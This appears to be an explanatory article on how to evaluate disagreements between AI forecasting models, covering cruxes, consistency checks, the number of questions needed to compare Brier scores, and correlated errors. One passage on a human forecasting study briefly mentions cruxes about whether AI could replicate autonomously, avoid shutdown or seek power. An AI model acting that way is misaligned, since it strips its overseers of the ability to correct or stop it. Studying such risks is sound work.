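The evaluator should also check that each model's answers are consistent. Suppose B gives C a 20% chance, and gives the budget a 90% chance of passing if C is true and 30% if it isn't. Those answers imply an overall forecast of 42%, so if B's actual forecast is 60%, its stated belief about C doesn't explain it. C also shouldn't nearly settle the question, since almost any two models will agree about the budget once they suppose that a majority has promised to vote for it. To guard against this, the evaluator can ask the models to suppose a different informative fact, one they already agree on. If the gap narrows just as much, the narrowing under C isn't evidence that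 C was the source of the disagreement.

For the unemployment question, C might be a 10% fall in job vacancies. Suppose both models give unemployment above 5% a 60% chance if vacancies fall that much and a 30% chance if they don't. If A gives the fall a 50% chance and B gives it 17%, they arrive at their forecasts of 45% and 35%. The evaluator can then look for a crux about vacancies, and repeat the search until it reaches a belief such as how quickly interest rates affect hiring.

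### How to find the cruxes

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (October 2026), David Reber and colleagues tested whether models can name their cruxes before they make a forecast. Their main experiment used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. They fixed the evidence in advance by preparing three scouting reports on each team. GPT-5.4 nano forecast each game nine times, once for each pairing of the two teams' reports.

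The researchers had the same model compare every pair of runs and list the factual questions on which the two runs disagreed. Separately, they gave it all the reports and asked it to predict the cruxes. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One crux that actually divided the runs was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

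They pooled 25 cruxes from each list and grouped those about the same fact. On average, 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "found" among the same cruxes. On 15 Metaculus events with about 30 forecasts each, the figures were 39.9% with the true labels and 70.9% with shuffled ones. The mismatch in that test is less surprising because every forecast involved a fresh web search, while the model that predicted the cruxes was given only the question.

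Part of the problem was that the model predicted vague cruxes. In the basketball test, 91% of the cruxes found by comparison stated a specific value, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. But asking for specific predictions didn't raise the overlap. Extracting the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better. The overlap was then 18.8%, which is below the shuffled figure of 25.1%.

Some of the cruxes may have been differences in information, because one run may have read a report that mentioned a fact while the other read one that omitted it. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally and didn't test whether changing the answer to a crux would change a forecast. The evaluator therefore still has to apply the crux test to the candidates their method produces.

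The study compares runs of one model. To find the cruxes between A and B, an evaluator would have to give every run the same notes and make three sets of comparisons: A's runs with B's, A's with each other, and B's with each other. With ten runs of each model, that is 100 pairs across the models and 45 within each. If nine of A's runs assume that vacancies will fall sharply and only two of B's do, the models differ on that question. If five runs of each model assume it, the runs differ but the models do not.

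The same third model should make all the comparisons, because the choice of model affects the results. From the same basketball forecasts, GPT-5.4 nano extracted 160 cruxes per game and Qwen3-32B extracted 59. Finally, the evaluator would run A and B again with each promising crux assumed true and then assumed false. Asking A to explain its disagreement with B is a poor substitute, since the models in the study were at most slightly better at predicting their own cruxes than another model's.

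### How much can one crux explain?

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured how well models find informative sub-questions, or cruxes. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, they gave eight models the same news articles, and each model proposed one crux that it expected to be settled within a certain 30-day period. Another model then determined when and how the crux was settled, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved around that time.

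The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. For a market at 50%, those scores correspond to the price moving to about 57%, 55% and 71%. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Market prices also react to other news, so the scores are a noisy measure of what the cruxes contributed.

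When Dai and colleagues gave other forecasting models the answer to Claude's crux, the average Brier score (the mean squared error of probability forecasts) still improved from 0.198 to 0.176. But a fact that moves every model's forecast by the same amount isn't a crux between A and B, so the benchmark can't show which facts would bring two models' forecasts together.

It does show how much the wording of a crux matters. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, Claude asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's model asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after the price had adjusted, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both named a number,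 24% had different answers. A and B therefore need exactly the same version of a crux, with a resolution rule as clear as the main question's.

People's disagreements can also be hard to trace to a single crux. Participants in the AI risk study spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of a concerned and a sceptical participant, the gap was 22.7 points, and the expected gap after learning the answer was 21.48, about 5% smaller.

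Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the small effect, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups were mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about AI safety research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. They also started from different general assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct.

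The Forecasting Research Institute argues that no single question is likely to close a large gap, because people would already disagree less if such a question existed. But it is mathematically possible, since one question closed the entire 36-point gap in the budget example. The argument seems to assume that people have discussed their views, found the facts they dispute and checked them. Two models that have never exchanged reasons may still have a large crux that nobody has examined. Even if fixing the answer to one crux hardly narrows the gap between A and B, their world models could still differ in many small ways.

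### How slowly outcomes decide

One outcome is very weak evidence of which model was right. A has the lower squared error if unemployment exceeds 5% (0.30 against B's 0.42), and B has the lower error if it doesn't (0.12 against A's 0.20). Even if B's 35% were exactly the right probability, A would have the lower error 35% of the time.

Over many questions, the better forecaster should have the lower Brier score. Suppose the true difference between two models' scores is 0.015, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of independent questions has to be

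n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.015]² = 28² ≈ 780

A difference of 0.015 is realistic, since Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by that much in Bosse and colleagues' study. If the standard deviation were 0.30, the evaluator would need about 3,100 questions to detect it.

Larger gaps between the models' forecasts are easier to judge. If B's forecasts are exactly right and A's differ from them by a gap g, A's Brier score will be worse by g² on average. Detecting that difference would take about 710 questions with a gap of 10 points, as in the unemployment example, or about 60 with a gap of 36 points, as in the budget example.

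The questions also have to be independent. If the evaluator asks ten questions about each event, and the score differences for the same event have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from 780 to about 2,900. Asking about 50 thresholds for next quarter's unemployment rate adds little information, because one surprise in the economy would affect them all.

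Many studies have far fewer questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 questions. The forecasts of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were very similar, while Grok 4's differed more. Removing Grok 4 from the best team of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That could mean Grok 4 has information the others lack, but the researchers report no confidence intervals, and they chose and scored the best team on the same questions. With a standard deviation of 0.15, 113 questions are enough to reliably detect only Brier differences of about 0.04 or more.

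Showing that combining two models' forecasts helps also doesn't establish that their world models differ, because averaging helps whether the gap between the forecasts comes from beliefs or from chance. The squared error of the average forecast is always lower than the average of the two squared errors, by a quarter of the squared gap. For a gap of 10 percentage points, the improvement is 0.0025.

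Outcomes may favour different sides on different kinds of question, and an overall score would hide this. *TimeSeek* (2026) examined 303 cases in which Claude's forecast was more than 20 points away from a prediction market's price. Claude did better than the market in 81% of the cases where the market was close to a toss-up, but in only 20% of those that looked easy from the market price. Hedging might explain some of the losses. If the market is at 97% and Claude says 70%, Claude may be reluctant to give extreme forecasts. But hedging can't explain a forecast of 75% when the market is at 50%.

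Using a third model to decide which model is right would be much faster than waiting for outcomes, but it may share one side's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers correct whenever they would have made the same error. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

### Shared errors and volatile subjects

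Agreement between two models needs checking too, because they may be wrong in the same way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If two models with this bias both forecast 45%, their agreement is little reason to trust the figure.

The correlation by itself is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than it looks, because the shared outcome alone can produce one that high. Suppose two people pick forecasts at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the questions resolve yes. Their forecasts have nothing to do with each other, but the correlation between their errors is

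0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 the variance of the forecasts. The paper's much lower figures for people come from earlier research rather than from the same questions. A fairer test would calculate the correlation for human forecasters on those questions, or compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no. The shared lean towards yes doesn't have this problem.

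Wide disagreement can also be misleading, because it may only reflect a volatile subject. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, studied an investment platform run by his own company. Seven "advisors", all versions of Gemini with different investment styles, forecast three-month returns for 232 assets on four occasions. Their average forecast was off by 10.3 percentage points in the 25% of cases where they agreed most, and by 21.1 points in the 25% where they agreed least.

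This link between disagreement and error seems to reflect how hard the assets were to forecast. Predicting that prices wouldn't change gave errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points on the same two groups. The advisors disagreed most about assets whose prices had recently moved a lot, which are hard to forecast. Among assets with similar volatility, there was no clear link between disagreement and error. All the advisors used Gemini, so the findings may not fully apply to models from different companies.

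An evaluator can allow for volatility by comparing each gap with the models' usual gap on similar subjects. Suppose A and B differ by 12 points on how much the oil price will rise, which is usual for them, and by 2 points on inflation, where they usually differ by half a point. The inflation forecast is then the better place to look for a difference in world models.
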